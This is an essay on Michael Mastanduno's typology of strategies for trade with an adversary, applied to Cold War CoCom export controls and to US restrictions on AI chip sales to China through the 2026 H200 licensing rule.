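# Mastanduno's Economic Containment and the Export Controls on AI Chips

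## Mastanduno's book and its three strategies for trading with an adversary

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which existed from 1949 to 1994, to agree on what they would not sell to communist countries. Interest in CoCom has revived because the United States is again restricting technology sales to a rival, this time China, focusing on advanced chips and the machines that make them. CoCom is the obvious precedent, and *Economic Containment*, by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, is a history of it.

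### How CoCom worked

American, British and French officials worked out CoCom in private after the Second World War and had a framework by November 1949. They probably never wrote it down. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that was not based on a treaty and not legally binding on its members. The informality suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet-bloc trade. Seven countries began work on 1 January 1950, and eight more had joined by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. Spain and Australia brought the membership to seventeen in the 1980s, according to Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article that compares CoCom with today's controls on China.

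The members kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. The first two caused little argument. Nearly all the disagreement was over the industrial list, which covered dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses), such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. Members agreed to embargo some of these goods, to sell others only up to a set quantity, and to sell a third group freely as long as they monitored the end user and reported the sale.

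A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask for an exception, which was permission for that one sale. Delegates met every week in Paris to consider the requests and had to agree unanimously to grant one. They granted most of them. Of the 1,087 requests that OTA counts for 1977, members rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those. American exporters also accounted for 419 of that year's requests, probably because computers featured heavily on the embargo list and American firms led the world in making them. As a last resort, a member could invoke its national interest and sell over the others' objections, which happened about a dozen times in thirty years.

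CoCom could not punish anyone, so enforcement depended on each member's own law, and American law also applied abroad. A French firm that had bought a licensed American product needed a new licence from Washington to resell it abroad, as an American firm would. A US export rule that binds foreign firms selling from outside the United States is called an extraterritorial control. The foreign direct product rule, which is important for chips, extends this principle to goods that foreigners make with US technology, so a chip made in Taiwan can require an American licence. Washington also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

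The members disbanded CoCom in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much looser. It has 42 participating countries, including Russia but not China, and has no named target. Its members share a control list and exchange information about exports, but each decides for itself whether to sell.

### Three strategies

In *Economic Containment*, Mastanduno (1993) examined how the Western allies coordinated controls on high technology, and why their cooperation was stronger at some times than at others. His second chapter, "Strategies for Trade with an Adversary", covers the strategies he used to organise the history that follows. The titles of the later chapters refer to the "rise and demise" of economic warfare in CoCom's first decade, the consolidation of a strategic embargo up to 1968, tactical linkage and the embargo's decline, and a second attempt at economic warfare after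 the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He had already set out the reasoning behind economic warfare and the strategic embargo in a 1985 *World Politics* article, "Strategies of Economic Containment".

In a strategic embargo, a government denies the adversary only goods and technologies that contribute directly and significantly to its military strength. The embargo aims to protect lead time, the number of years by which one side is ahead of the other in a technology. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Such a lead shrinks as the adversary learns, so the embargo has to last as long as the military rivalry does, and officials must keep revising the lists of controlled items.

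Each ally gives up few sales, but all of them must give up the same ones. Lind and Mastanduno point out that firms and governments comply more readily when they expect little disruption to their trade. The embargo fails when one supplier sells the restricted goods anyway. American businessmen in the 1970s often cited the French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland, which OTA thought had probably already helped Soviet chip-making. The embargo can also fail more slowly, as officials lose a clear sense of what "directly and significantly" means and the list grows.

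In economic warfare, the government denies trade broadly to weaken the whole economy on which the adversary's military power rests. Mastanduno's *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988) shows how this differs from a strategic embargo, using two lists that American officials kept early in the Cold War. List 1A held items of direct military use or advanced technology, 167 of them in early 1950. List 1B held roughly 300 more of general industrial significance. A government running a strategic embargo needs something like List 1A, but if it also insists on restricting the items on List 1B, it has moved to economic warfare.

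Economic warfare damages the adversary by slowing its growth, an effect that builds over many years and is hard to see as it happens. Allies, however, lose trade immediately. American planners estimated that Western Europe would need to import $5–6 billion of goods from the East during the Marshall Plan years and export a similar amount in return. Mastanduno judged that winning allied support was by far the hardest task American officials faced in economic warfare. Without that support, the adversary buys elsewhere. Even with it, a large country can make the goods at home at a higher price and end up less dependent than before.

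In tactical linkage, a government loosens or tightens trade to reward or punish particular conduct, so what it withholds, such as wheat or cheap credit, need not have military value. The restriction should be short, or at least easy to lift, because a penalty that stays in place whatever the adversary does gives it no reason to change its behavior.

The record of this strategy is mixed. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 tied normal tariffs and official credit for communist countries to their citizens' freedom to emigrate. Romania and Hungary gave assurances and got the benefits, but the amendment led to the scrapping of the trade agreement with the Soviet Union. West German governments before 1969 tried both threats and inducements to move Moscow on German reunification, and OTA found that they obtained only marginal compromises. Linkage may be the most tiresome strategy for allies, since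 they have to turn their own trade on and off because of another country's dispute. Lind and Mastanduno record the "consternation" of American partners when Washington used controls to reward and punish.

A fourth option, which none of the book's chapter titles mention, is to trade freely over the long term so that the adversary comes to have a stake in good relations. This is sometimes called structural linkage. In the 1940s some American officials considered drawing the Soviet Union into the Western order, an idea the historian John Lewis Gaddis calls "containment by integration". Many West German exporters later argued that trade would give Moscow an interest in the stability of the West. Such a policy needs decades, and its supporters would deny the adversary very little.

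### The Kama River truck plant

The strategies can lead to quite different decisions about the same sale. The Kama River plant, or KamAZ, was the centrepiece of a Soviet plan to modernise transport, and it produced its first trucks in 1976. *Truck Production at the Soviet Kama River Plant* (1985), a declassified CIA assessment, valued the plant's Western equipment and engineering at nearly $1.3 billion, including about $500 million from American firms. Swindell-Dressler supplied automated foundries unlike any others in the Soviet Union, Ingersoll-Rand an engine assembly line, and IBM the computer that controlled the foundry.

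On 31 December 1979, days after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan began, the acting US commerce secretary signed a confidential memorandum reporting that Soviet forces there had Kama trucks with them. Clyde Farnsworth broke the story in the *New York Times* in *Soviet Is Using Trucks U.S. Technology Built in Afghan Operations* (1980), and noted that the agreement on American help did not restrict how the trucks could be used.

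An official applying a strategic embargo in 1971 would probably have approved most of the equipment for the KamAZ truck plant. Trucks are ordinary goods, and much of the equipment was available from Europe and Japan. Even in 1985 the CIA believed that KamAZ made no engines for tanks or armoured carriers, and that its casting equipment would be difficult to convert to twelve-cylinder engines. The computers would have been the hardest to get approved, because computers often appeared on the embargo list.

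The delivery figures don't clearly show that Afghanistan proved this official wrong. About 14,000 Kama trucks went to the Soviet military between 1976 and 1981, at least 5 percent of output, and all were highway models that served mainly behind the lines. Deliveries rose steeply from 1982, after a cross-country version appeared, and the CIA expected the military to take 20 to 30 percent of output once the plant reached capacity. The trucks were useful to the military, since a transport unit that swapped 5-ton trucks for 8-ton Kamas could carry about 60 percent more without extra drivers or fuel. But 20 to 30 percent was also roughly the military's share of Soviet truck production in general. Refusing to supply Kama on this ground would have meant refusing every truck factory, and the embargo would no longer have been selective.

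An official practising economic warfare would have accepted that conclusion and still refused the whole project, even if no truck ever reached the army, because the strategy aims to deny an adversary the time that Western help saves it. The CIA judged that this help brought the plant into production at least five years sooner and spared a Soviet machine-building industry that was already under strain.

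There are two difficulties with this. West European and Japanese firms held about three-fifths of the contracts by value, so an American refusal would have done little unless the allies joined it. A country also loses less from a refusal to sell when it can't make good use of the equipment, and Soviet managers got less out of it than the price suggests. They bought 86 automatic riveting machines for about $3.2 million, and within two years abuse, vandalism and theft had put most of them out of action.

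Under tactical linkage, the decision depends on Moscow's behaviour and hardly at all on the properties of the plant. This fits Washington's conduct fairly well. Yungblyud and Ilyin (2023) observe that linkage runs through the published Soviet and American documents of 1969 to 1972. In June 1971, Ernest Johnston (1971) wrote to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, about Kama in *Henry Ford and the Kama River Project*. That November the commerce secretary, Maurice Stans, wanted the pending Kama licences approved before he left for Moscow. According to a State Department historical note, memoranda on the trip by Kissinger and his aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt stressed that Stans was going to explore wider trade, not to make specific commitments. The American share of the project went ahead, at a time when officials held it up as a leading example of the Soviet commitment to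 East–West trade. After Afghanistan and the crackdown in Poland, the United States cut off new equipment and spare parts. The approval and the embargo look inconsistent if judged by what trucks do for an army, but they are consistent as linkage because Soviet behaviour had changed.

Big capital projects are attractive as rewards, but threatening to cut them off works poorly. By 1981 most of the leverage had gone, because a foundry can't be taken back once it has been supplied. The CIA found that the embargo caused short-term disruption and delayed some production, but that the plant's managers then generally got what they needed from Western Europe, Japan or Soviet factories. When Washington stopped an American firm from selling them an engine assembly line, Soviet buyers ordered one from Fiat.

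### Førland's continuum

The historian Tor Egil Førland criticizes Mastanduno's division between a strategic embargo and economic warfare. In *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, Førland (1991) treats economic warfare as a continuum of policies that all aim to weaken the economic base of an adversary's power. He sees a strategic embargo as a tool that a government can use either to wage economic warfare or merely to control predominantly military items. He agrees with Mastanduno that CoCom was never meant to coerce Soviet leaders into better conduct, which separates it from ordinary sanctions and from linkage.

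His case depends on what makes a good "strategic". On the economic view he describes, a good is strategic if the adversary needs it for its strategy and is relatively inefficient at making it. In an invented example, a Soviet industry would need 100 units of labour and materials to build a foundry line, but it can buy one abroad with exports that take 40 units to produce. The purchase frees 60 units, which planners can put into tractors or tanks. If planners can move resources from one use to another, importing the foundry line brings much the same military gain as importing a radar component that saves 60 units. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning would restrict almost all trade. Førland notes that in both world wars, attempts to stop only strategic goods ended as embargoes on almost everything.

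*The American Way of Economic Warfare*, a historian's conference paper, extends the term even further, to positive measures the United States took to raise its power relative to the Soviet Union. A definition that broad might include even a profitable sale, so it isn't much use for distinguishing one policy from another.

Førland seems to be right about the economics. Kama supports his view, since it may well have helped Soviet power most by relieving the strain on other factories, a benefit that no list of military items would capture. His definition also guards against taking governments at their word, because officials can describe a list as narrowly military while hoping it will hold back an entire industry.

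But the sharper line is still useful, because allied governments behaved as though it existed. OTA asked officials in West Germany, France and Japan what would happen if CoCom vanished. They insisted that they would keep their own controls on military technology. OTA itself expected that European governments would then relax their controls on dual-use industrial exports. OTA admitted that the interviews were impressionistic, but the answers were strikingly uniform. They suggest that allied consent stopped somewhere near the boundary between Mastanduno's two strategies, which the economics of strategic goods would not have predicted.

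The distinction also helps identify a government's strategy, which an outsider often cannot infer from a list of banned goods. One test is what would persuade a licensing officer to approve a sale. In a strategic embargo, good evidence that a machine will stay in civilian hands should count for a lot. In economic warfare it counts for little, because the officer also wants to prevent civilian gains. Under linkage, approval depends on Soviet political conduct, such as in Afghanistan or Poland.

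The limits of allied consent did shift, however. For a few years after the Korean War broke out, the West Europeans themselves moved a good way towards economic warfare, before they pressed for the 1954 cuts to the control lists.

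## Why allied controls on the Soviet bloc tightened and then eroded

### The Korean War and the threat to cut aid

Before the Korean War, American officials had little success in persuading West European governments to put rearmament ahead of economic recovery. Norway, Denmark and Belgium were especially wary of the strategic risks of economic warfare because they were exposed to Soviet attack and had been under German occupation a few years earlier. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Western Europe became more open to economic warfare. In *Trade as a strategic weapon*, Mastanduno links this change to fear of a Soviet attack, though he adds that the fear may not have been well founded. By 19 September, the American, British and French foreign ministers had agreed a joint minute on export controls.

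The allies went furthest against China, which entered the Korean War in autumn 1950. According to Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, the United States had a complete embargo on China by December 1950. In January 1952 CoCom's members made their controls on China stricter than those on the Soviet Union, a gap that became known as the "China differential".

Historians disagree about how much of this the allies did willingly. The economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, in *Western Economic Warfare, 1947–1967* (1968), attributed their compliance to American threats to cut off aid. That is plausible, because Western Europe relied partly on Marshall Plan money and Congress passed the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, usually called the Battle Act, in 1951. Under this law, a country that would not help control strategic exports to the Soviet Union risked losing its American economic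 assistance, as Wallerstein and Snyder explain in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (1991).

Mastanduno thinks the threat mattered much less, because the officials who would have had to carry it out didn't want to. Early in 1950 the Commerce and Defense departments suggested coercing the allies if top-level talks failed, but the State Department objected and prevailed. The pressure for punishment came mainly from Congress, where Senators Kem, Wherry and Malone proposed a bill that would have left the president no discretion. Senator John Sparkman was pivotal in steering the Senate to Battle's milder version, whose exception clause let the president continue aid to a country that had shipped controlled goods. Officials had already used similar latitude under an earlier aid amendment, when the National Security Council drew up a list of countries to exempt, with arguments for each.

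The timing supports Mastanduno's account, at least for the start of the tightening. The three foreign ministers reached their agreement eleven months before the Senate debated the Battle Act. But the threat of sanctions could still have worked without being carried out, because no European minister in 1951 could be sure that the president would go on granting exceptions.

Japan is also an awkward case for Mastanduno's argument. Gray describes "intense pressure" from the US defense secretary, Robert Lovett, in 1952, after which Japan's representative in Washington conceded that Tokyo would follow American embargoes on China, including any that Washington might add later. This concession was large, since American officials estimated that China had taken 18 percent of Japan's exports and supplied 25 percent of its imports. Because Mastanduno's article is mainly about Western Europe, Japan limits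 his argument more than it refutes it. The likeliest explanation is that fear was the main influence in Europe, while American leverage mattered more in Japan, which had only just emerged from American occupation.

### The 1954 cuts and the narrow embargo

After the Korean armistice of July 1953, the British led the push for shorter lists. CoCom's members agreed on these cuts in August 1954:

| CoCom list | Items before | Items after |
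|---|---|---|
| List I (embargo) | 270 | 167 |
| List II (limited quantities) | 80 | 23 |
| List III (surveillance) | 124 | 62 |
| Total | 474 | 252 |

The United States had been controlling another 113 items on its own, so the cuts left its controls much stricter than those of its allies. American officials worried that they might have to apply controls against Western Europe itself, presumably to stop American goods from reaching the East through countries with looser rules. The Eisenhower administration was unwilling to do this and accepted the compromise. In a tacit exchange for the shorter lists, the other members agreed to enforce the remaining controls better, which the shorter lists also made easier.

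Mastanduno's two accounts of what Washington then did with its own list don't quite match. In *Trade as a strategic weapon*, he reports that the new American list was "substantially comparable" to CoCom's. In *The United States Defiant*, his 1991 article on postwar export controls, American controls stay largely at their Korean War level while CoCom loosens its own in 1954, 1957 and 1958. Licensing practice may explain part of the difference, since officials in the 1950s rejected most applications to sell to the East regardless of what was on the list.

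CoCom worked best in the 1960s. Lind and Mastanduno, citing the book, judge that it worked reasonably well in that decade, when its members had settled on a narrow strategic embargo. From the late 1950s, the United States generally deferred to its partners on how long the control lists should be and negotiated with them over enforcement. Allied firms could sell most of what Eastern Europe wanted, and demand there for Western technology and machinery was growing quickly.

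The United States' own policy was still closer to economic warfare. In 1962 Congress amended the export control law to cover goods that might add to an adversary's "military or economic potential", and made it harder for the president to relax controls. American companies bore the cost of the gap between American and allied controls, but for years they hardly complained. They had little business in the East and did not want to be accused of trading with the enemy.

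### Détente and the Bucy Report

By the late 1960s American firms were losing ground abroad and had begun to lobby against the extra controls. In the Export Administration Act of 1969, Congress called for a shorter American list. The Nixon administration also wanted more trade with Moscow, but only in return for political concessions. Henry Kissinger regarded trade without them as a gift, and the administration made no serious cuts to the list until 1973, after it had obtained Soviet concessions.

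This tactical linkage continued under President Carter. To have something to bargain with, his officials added items to the American list, including oil and gas exploration equipment and common computer products that CoCom allowed its members to sell. At other times the State Department favoured easing controls to encourage arms agreements. Companies complained that this "light switch" diplomacy made it hard to sign contracts. The allies had agreed to keep military technology from the Soviet Union, but they refused to let Washington use CoCom in its other disputes with Moscow.

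Meanwhile, the members were making more and more exceptions to the embargo. Lind and Mastanduno, using data from the book, write that there were thousands a year during détente. That may be truer of the busiest years than of the whole period, since OTA's count for 1977 was just over one thousand. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped them improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles.

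The sale set a poor example. As the United States asked for more exceptions, other CoCom members did too, and some began exporting without asking. French firms broke the rules by selling the Soviets advanced milling machines. French officials later explained that the machines were only slightly above the control limits, that détente was in fashion at the time and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

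To check this drift, the Pentagon asked a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, to study technology controls. The Bucy Report of 1976 sensibly argued that officials spent too much effort on finished products and too little on design and manufacturing know-how. Selling a country one computer helps it less than teaching it to make computers, because it can then keep making them. The report recommended concentrating on a small set of critical technologies and the "keystone equipment" needed to use them. The task force expected this to produce a shorter list.

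The list got longer, partly because know-how is harder to classify than a product. An official can ask who will use a particular machine and for what, but knowledge of how to make polymers or circuits is useful to both civilian and military factories. The task force had argued that even commercial computers could improve Soviet users' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology, an argument that set no clear limit on what to control. In 1978 the government asked Bucy about Dresser Industries' $144 million application to export technology for deep-well drilling and drill-bit manufacture, and he advised that this technology was also critical.

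The way the Pentagon's new list was compiled made things worse. From 1977 the armed services, NASA, the intelligence agencies and several departments each nominated technologies for it, with little thought for whether anyone could control them. Four years later it included videodisk recording and polymeric materials. Thane Gustafson, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, thought the entire Commerce Department would have been too small to administer it. Industry stopped the Pentagon from replacing the existing list with this one, but American delegates often drew on the new list for their proposals in CoCom. Congress had by then endorsed the Bucy recommendations in the export law of 1979.

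The Carter administration rejected one of the task force's proposals, to restrict technology sales to friendly Western countries as well, because it thought the economic and diplomatic costs would outweigh the security benefits. The Reagan administration was much less cautious.

### The Siberian pipeline

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 brought the allies closer together for a time. President Carter halted licences for technology exports to the Soviet Union and restricted grain sales. CoCom's members adopted a "no exceptions" policy, agreeing not to propose individual exceptions for Soviet buyers while the occupation lasted. The policy tightened controls, but it applied only to items already on the embargo list. American officials also urged their partners to restrict more personal computers, which were already widely available.

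Meanwhile, West European governments were planning to help build a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to their countries. Since the late 1970s, American officials had voiced concern that Western Europe would come to depend on Soviet gas. The Reagan administration also objected because it saw a chance to worsen the Soviet industrial slowdown and force Soviet leaders into harder choices between consumption, investment and defence. The allies had not agreed to this return to economic warfare.

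In December 1981 the Polish government declared martial law. The US government responded by restricting exports of oil and gas equipment, including pipelaying equipment, to the Soviet Union. European firms could still supply the Soviet pipeline project, some of them using American parts or designs, so on 22 June 1982 the administration extended its controls to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to European firms that made equipment under American licences. The new rules also covered contracts these firms had already signed.

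European governments were furious. The European Community protested that the rules violated international law, and Britain and France used blocking statutes to forbid companies on their territory to comply. Margaret Thatcher, normally a close ally of Reagan, said she was "deeply wounded by a friend", since the policy was costing jobs in Britain during a slump. The British also resented that the United States was still selling wheat to the Soviet Union. European governments told their firms to fulfil the contracts, and Washington penalised those that did. It later lifted the pipeline sanctions, after American companies had also lobbied against them.

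The embargo barely affected the Soviet Union, according to Antony Blinken's 1987 history of the crisis, which Lind and Mastanduno quote. It did more harm to CoCom. Wallerstein and Snyder believe that the affair made CoCom's leading members suspicious of American motives for years, and that these members often failed or refused to distinguish American foreign policy from the aims they all shared. Afterwards, no member besides the United States agreed to make intrusive checks on how buyers used dual-use goods, or to require permission for re-exports.

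### Rebuilding CoCom

Even so, the members strengthened CoCom in the following years. The United States put money and staff into modernising the Paris headquarters. A 1985 meeting, described in a National Academies study, introduced continuous reviews of the control lists and drew attention to goods that disappeared in transit. The members tightened some of their licensing and enforcement, and took advice from a new group with military expertise. American diplomats also persuaded several suppliers outside CoCom, including Sweden, Austria and South Korea, to tighten their controls.

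Washington combined this persuasion with pressure. Firms in Britain, West Germany and elsewhere faced licensing delays and the possible loss of American components. The British company International Computers Ltd. complained that the US government wanted it to get export licences for the knowledge in the heads of American engineers it had hired. By the mid-1980s, foreign manufacturers were replacing American suppliers in the sectors where controls were strictest. A National Academies panel published an estimate that export controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. For a while it looked as though Congress and the White House might relax the controls.

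Two months after the panel reported in 1987, news broke that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, had sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines earlier in the decade. A Leningrad shipyard had used them to make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines much harder for NATO to track. The companies had shipped the machines directly rather than through a third country. Galeev and Sastry report in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the Norwegian trade ministry listed Norway's share of the shipment as spare parts for a civilian facility, while Japan's trade ministry recorded the machines as older models that CoCom did not control.

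The Toshiba affair grew out of the lax controls of the détente years. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and serious talk of liberalising controls ended for the rest of Reagan's presidency. Mastanduno found it hard to tell whether Congress was punishing Toshiba for the diversion or for its success in the American market.

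### How much American leadership explains

Mastanduno explains these ups and downs mainly by how the United States led. Any member could in principle veto a change to the lists, but he argues that in practice the United States held the veto, so its conduct mattered more than any other member's. Cooperation held up when the United States accepted short lists and bargained for enforcement, as it did after 1954. It suffered when American officials sought exceptions for their own firms, used the controls to reward and punish Moscow, or tried to impose a wider embargo than their partners wanted.

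American domestic politics made good leadership hard to sustain. In *The United States Defiant*, Mastanduno describes a system in which officials decided licence applications in secret and courts could not review their decisions. A single department could stall a proposal to relax controls, and approving a sale that later helped the Soviet military was riskier for an official than refusing a harmless one. In Western Europe and Japan, officials drew up the lists with business and tried to keep the burden low. About once a decade, reformers in Washington made a major attempt to loosen the system, but opponents usually weakened or reversed the reforms. The dissertation *America's Commercial Cold War* supports part of this account. It finds that successive presidents wanted flexible control over trade with the East but could not get it because power was spread across the US government and the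 alliance.

Changing fear of the Soviet Union could explain much of the same history without reference to leadership. The allies tightened controls after the Korean War began and after the invasion of Afghanistan, and relaxed them after the Korean armistice and during détente. Gray concludes from the China differential, which the allies had abandoned by 1957, that they tolerated the strictest controls only while the threat felt immediate. Fear seems to explain the big swings. Skilful diplomacy alone probably could not have produced the controls of 1951, since American officials had tried without much success until the war began.

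Fear of the Soviet Union explains less about the early 1980s. The allies accepted the "no exceptions" policy in 1980, defied Washington over the pipeline in 1982, and were strengthening CoCom by 1985, and Soviet troops were in Afghanistan throughout. Europeans may never have seen the threat as Washington did. A West German account published by the National Academies attributes the discord within the alliance partly to different beliefs about the East–West conflict and partly to a dispute over whether to use export controls as sanctions. But the sanctions dispute was about American policy rather than the perceived threat, and it was much more prominent in 1982 than in 1980 or 1985.

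Commercial interest also explains part of the allies' behavior. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded about a tenth of CoCom members' total trade, but it mattered a great deal to particular firms. The pipeline was worth more to European industry than most of what the "no exceptions" policy stopped, so the allies would probably have put up some of their resistance in 1982 however Washington had treated them. Commercial interest explains why the allies always wanted shorter control lists than the Americans did, but it explains less well why they sometimes agreed to tighter ones, since the contracts were just as attractive in those years.

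Fear and commerce seem to have set the limit on what the allies would accept, while American leadership affected how well CoCom worked within it. This account gives leadership a smaller role than Mastanduno does. *International Institutions and Economic Sanctions* (1995), a review of his book in *World Politics*, also points out that because he concentrates on American power, he doesn't examine how far cooperation depended on the balance of power among all the members. This omission matters for the 1970s and 1980s, when West European and Japanese firms could supply much more of what the Soviets wanted than they could in 1950. An American policy that worked in the 1950s might have failed thirty years later even with equally capable leadership.

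The final round of cuts fits this reading. By 1990 Soviet power in Eastern Europe was collapsing, and the Bush administration feared that cooperation in CoCom would collapse too unless the United States moved first. That June the administration agreed to scrap the dual-use list and write a new one. In May 1991 the members adopted a short "core list" much like the one Bucy's task force seems to have intended fifteen years earlier. Even then, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency persuaded the administration to resist relaxing controls on computers and telecommunications, where Western firms were competing hardest to sell.

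## Which of the three strategies the US chip controls follow

In 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which gave the president broad power to restrict exports, with no expiry date. The Cold War export law had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had relied on emergency powers since. Lind and Mastanduno trace the controls on China up to 2025, but they don't assign the chip rules to the three strategies in Mastanduno's book, so the strategy each rule follows has to be inferred from the definitions.

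### From Huawei to high-bandwidth memory

The first Trump administration targeted individual companies. It barred ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm, from buying American products for violating US sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Trump lifted the ban after China's president, Xi Jinping, personally asked him to. This was close to tactical linkage, since the administration imposed a penalty for particular conduct and lifted it as a favour.

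Huawei, China's largest telecoms company, got no such reprieve. US officials put it on the Entity List, again citing Iran, and cut off its access to American chip technology. Lind and Mastanduno describe the aim as keeping Huawei's equipment out of the world's 5G networks. None of the three strategies fits this well. The restriction lasted too long for linkage, the worry about 5G was more about other countries' networks than the Chinese army, and the restriction targeted one company rather than China's whole economy.

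In October 2022 the Biden administration began targeting the Chinese chip industry as a whole, mainly because of AI. Training a large AI model involves adjusting billions of numbers over and over, and thousands of chips share the work. Each chip has to quickly calculate, fetch data from memory and exchange results with the others. A developer whose chips are slow at any of these needs more chips, time and electricity to train the same model. The new rules restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on processing speed and on the speed of connections between chips. They also restricted sales of the equipment needed to make advanced chips, so that Chinese firms could not simply produce their own.

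Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with versions for China whose slower connections kept them within the limits. So in October 2023 officials switched to relying mainly on "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Chips scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence, as did some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area. The update also added several dozen chipmaking technologies and materials and extended licensing to 43 more countries to stop Chinese subsidiaries from buying there.

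In December 2024 the administration restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, some software tools and high-bandwidth memory. This memory is made of stacked chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data, and without it a fast processor is idle much of the time. Gregory Allen, an analyst whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, points out that the earlier rules concentrated on processors and left Chinese firms free to buy huge volumes of this memory. Restricting the memory therefore also hurt Chinese companies that designed their own AI chips.

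### A small yard or a whole industry

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as a "high fence" around a "small yard", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies while other trade continued. That describes a strategic embargo well. Thea Rozman Kendler, a Commerce Department official, promised a "scalpel approach" that would reduce Chinese military capabilities without unduly disturbing ordinary commerce. In Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, a podcast interview with both authors, Lind recalls that Biden officials had fairly realistic hopes of slowing China down and keeping the American lead for as long as possible. Pentagon officials made the same lead-time argument for CoCom.

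But Sullivan also said in September 2022 that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips, and had to keep as large a lead as possible. Officials protecting a lead of a certain size can at some point decide that the controls are strict enough, but it is much harder to see where they would stop if they wanted the largest possible lead.

The best evidence for economic warfare is that the rules hardly distinguished between buyers. Until January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, officials reviewed applications to sell the most advanced chips to China with a presumption of denial. Even a Chinese company with good evidence that it would use the chips for online shopping was unlikely to get them. The December 2024 rules also suggest economic warfare. Lind and Mastanduno cite studies that found the Biden team widened the controls partly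 to close loopholes and partly to prevent China from relying on its own champions, such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

Some members of Congress wanted to go much further. Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer argued in 2023 that trade helped China build up its military, and said, "We've got to stop everything going to China." Congress also debated a bill to cut China off from all American semiconductor technology, including the technology for older chips, where the fear was that China would dominate the market. This is clearly the reasoning of economic warfare, but it shows only that the government was under pressure, since the chip rules of 2022 to 2024 did not restrict most trade with China.

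Judging by the range of goods they covered, those rules seem to have been a strategic embargo, but officials applied them to one industry with much of the severity of economic warfare. Førland's objection to Mastanduno's distinction is stronger here than it was for the Kama truck plant. AI chips could both raise productivity across the Chinese economy and help China's army, and nobody can say in advance which use will matter more.

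*US economic statecraft and great power competition*, an article published by Cambridge University Press, uses a different, four-part scheme that separates technological containment from economic containment. The chip rules would go under technological containment, and Luetkemeyer's proposal under economic containment. This scheme is easier to apply to the rules of 2022 to 2024 because it doesn't require deciding whether a ban on AI chips is really military. But CoCom's members had agreed on military purpose, so a government that wants to know how far its allies will follow still needs to ask, as Mastanduno did, whether a control's purpose is military.

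### The H20 and tactical linkage

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 limits. Its total processing performance is only about 2,400, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the second Trump administration restricted it anyway. Nvidia disclosed that officials had cited the risk that the chip would be used in Chinese supercomputers, which is an argument for a strategic embargo. The administration also restricted American software for designing chips.

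Three months later the administration told Nvidia it could resume H20 shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By August it was allowing sales of the H20 and the design software, reportedly because China had agreed to relax its controls on critical minerals. Mastanduno mentions on the podcast that Washington also wanted China to buy more American soybeans.

Calling this tactical linkage is again an inference, but a safe one. The H20 was as useful to a Chinese supercomputer in August as it had been in April, but China's conduct over minerals had changed. Lind and Mastanduno come close to using the label themselves when they complain that officials who trade export controls as "negotiating chits" harm the broader aim of limiting China's military.

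Unlike Nixon in his dealings with Moscow, Washington was bargaining partly to regain critical minerals that its rival had withheld. China banned exports of some of these minerals to the United States in December 2024 in retaliation for Biden's chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Its mineral controls helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. Both governments were practising linkage, and China may have been better at it.

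### Selling the H200

As part of the H20 deal, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales to China. On 8 December, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect on 15 January 2026, offering case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes of data per second (BIS 2026). Applicants have to certify that there is enough supply in the United States, submit the chips to independent testing there and check their customers, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The payment is a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the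 chips have to enter the United States for testing, and the importer would presumably pay 25 percent at that point, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the payment is collected on import.

The customer checks would suit a strategic embargo, but the payment suits none of the three strategies. The seller's 25 percent payment does not make a chip less useful to an army, and the money comes from the chip trade, so it is not a concession by Beijing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the sales by arguing that wider use of American technology would help the United States keep its lead in AI, according to *Trump heads to China amid Nvidia scandal* (2026). His argument resembles the old case for long-term free trade with an adversary,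 except that Huang hoped more for Chinese dependence on American products than for good relations.

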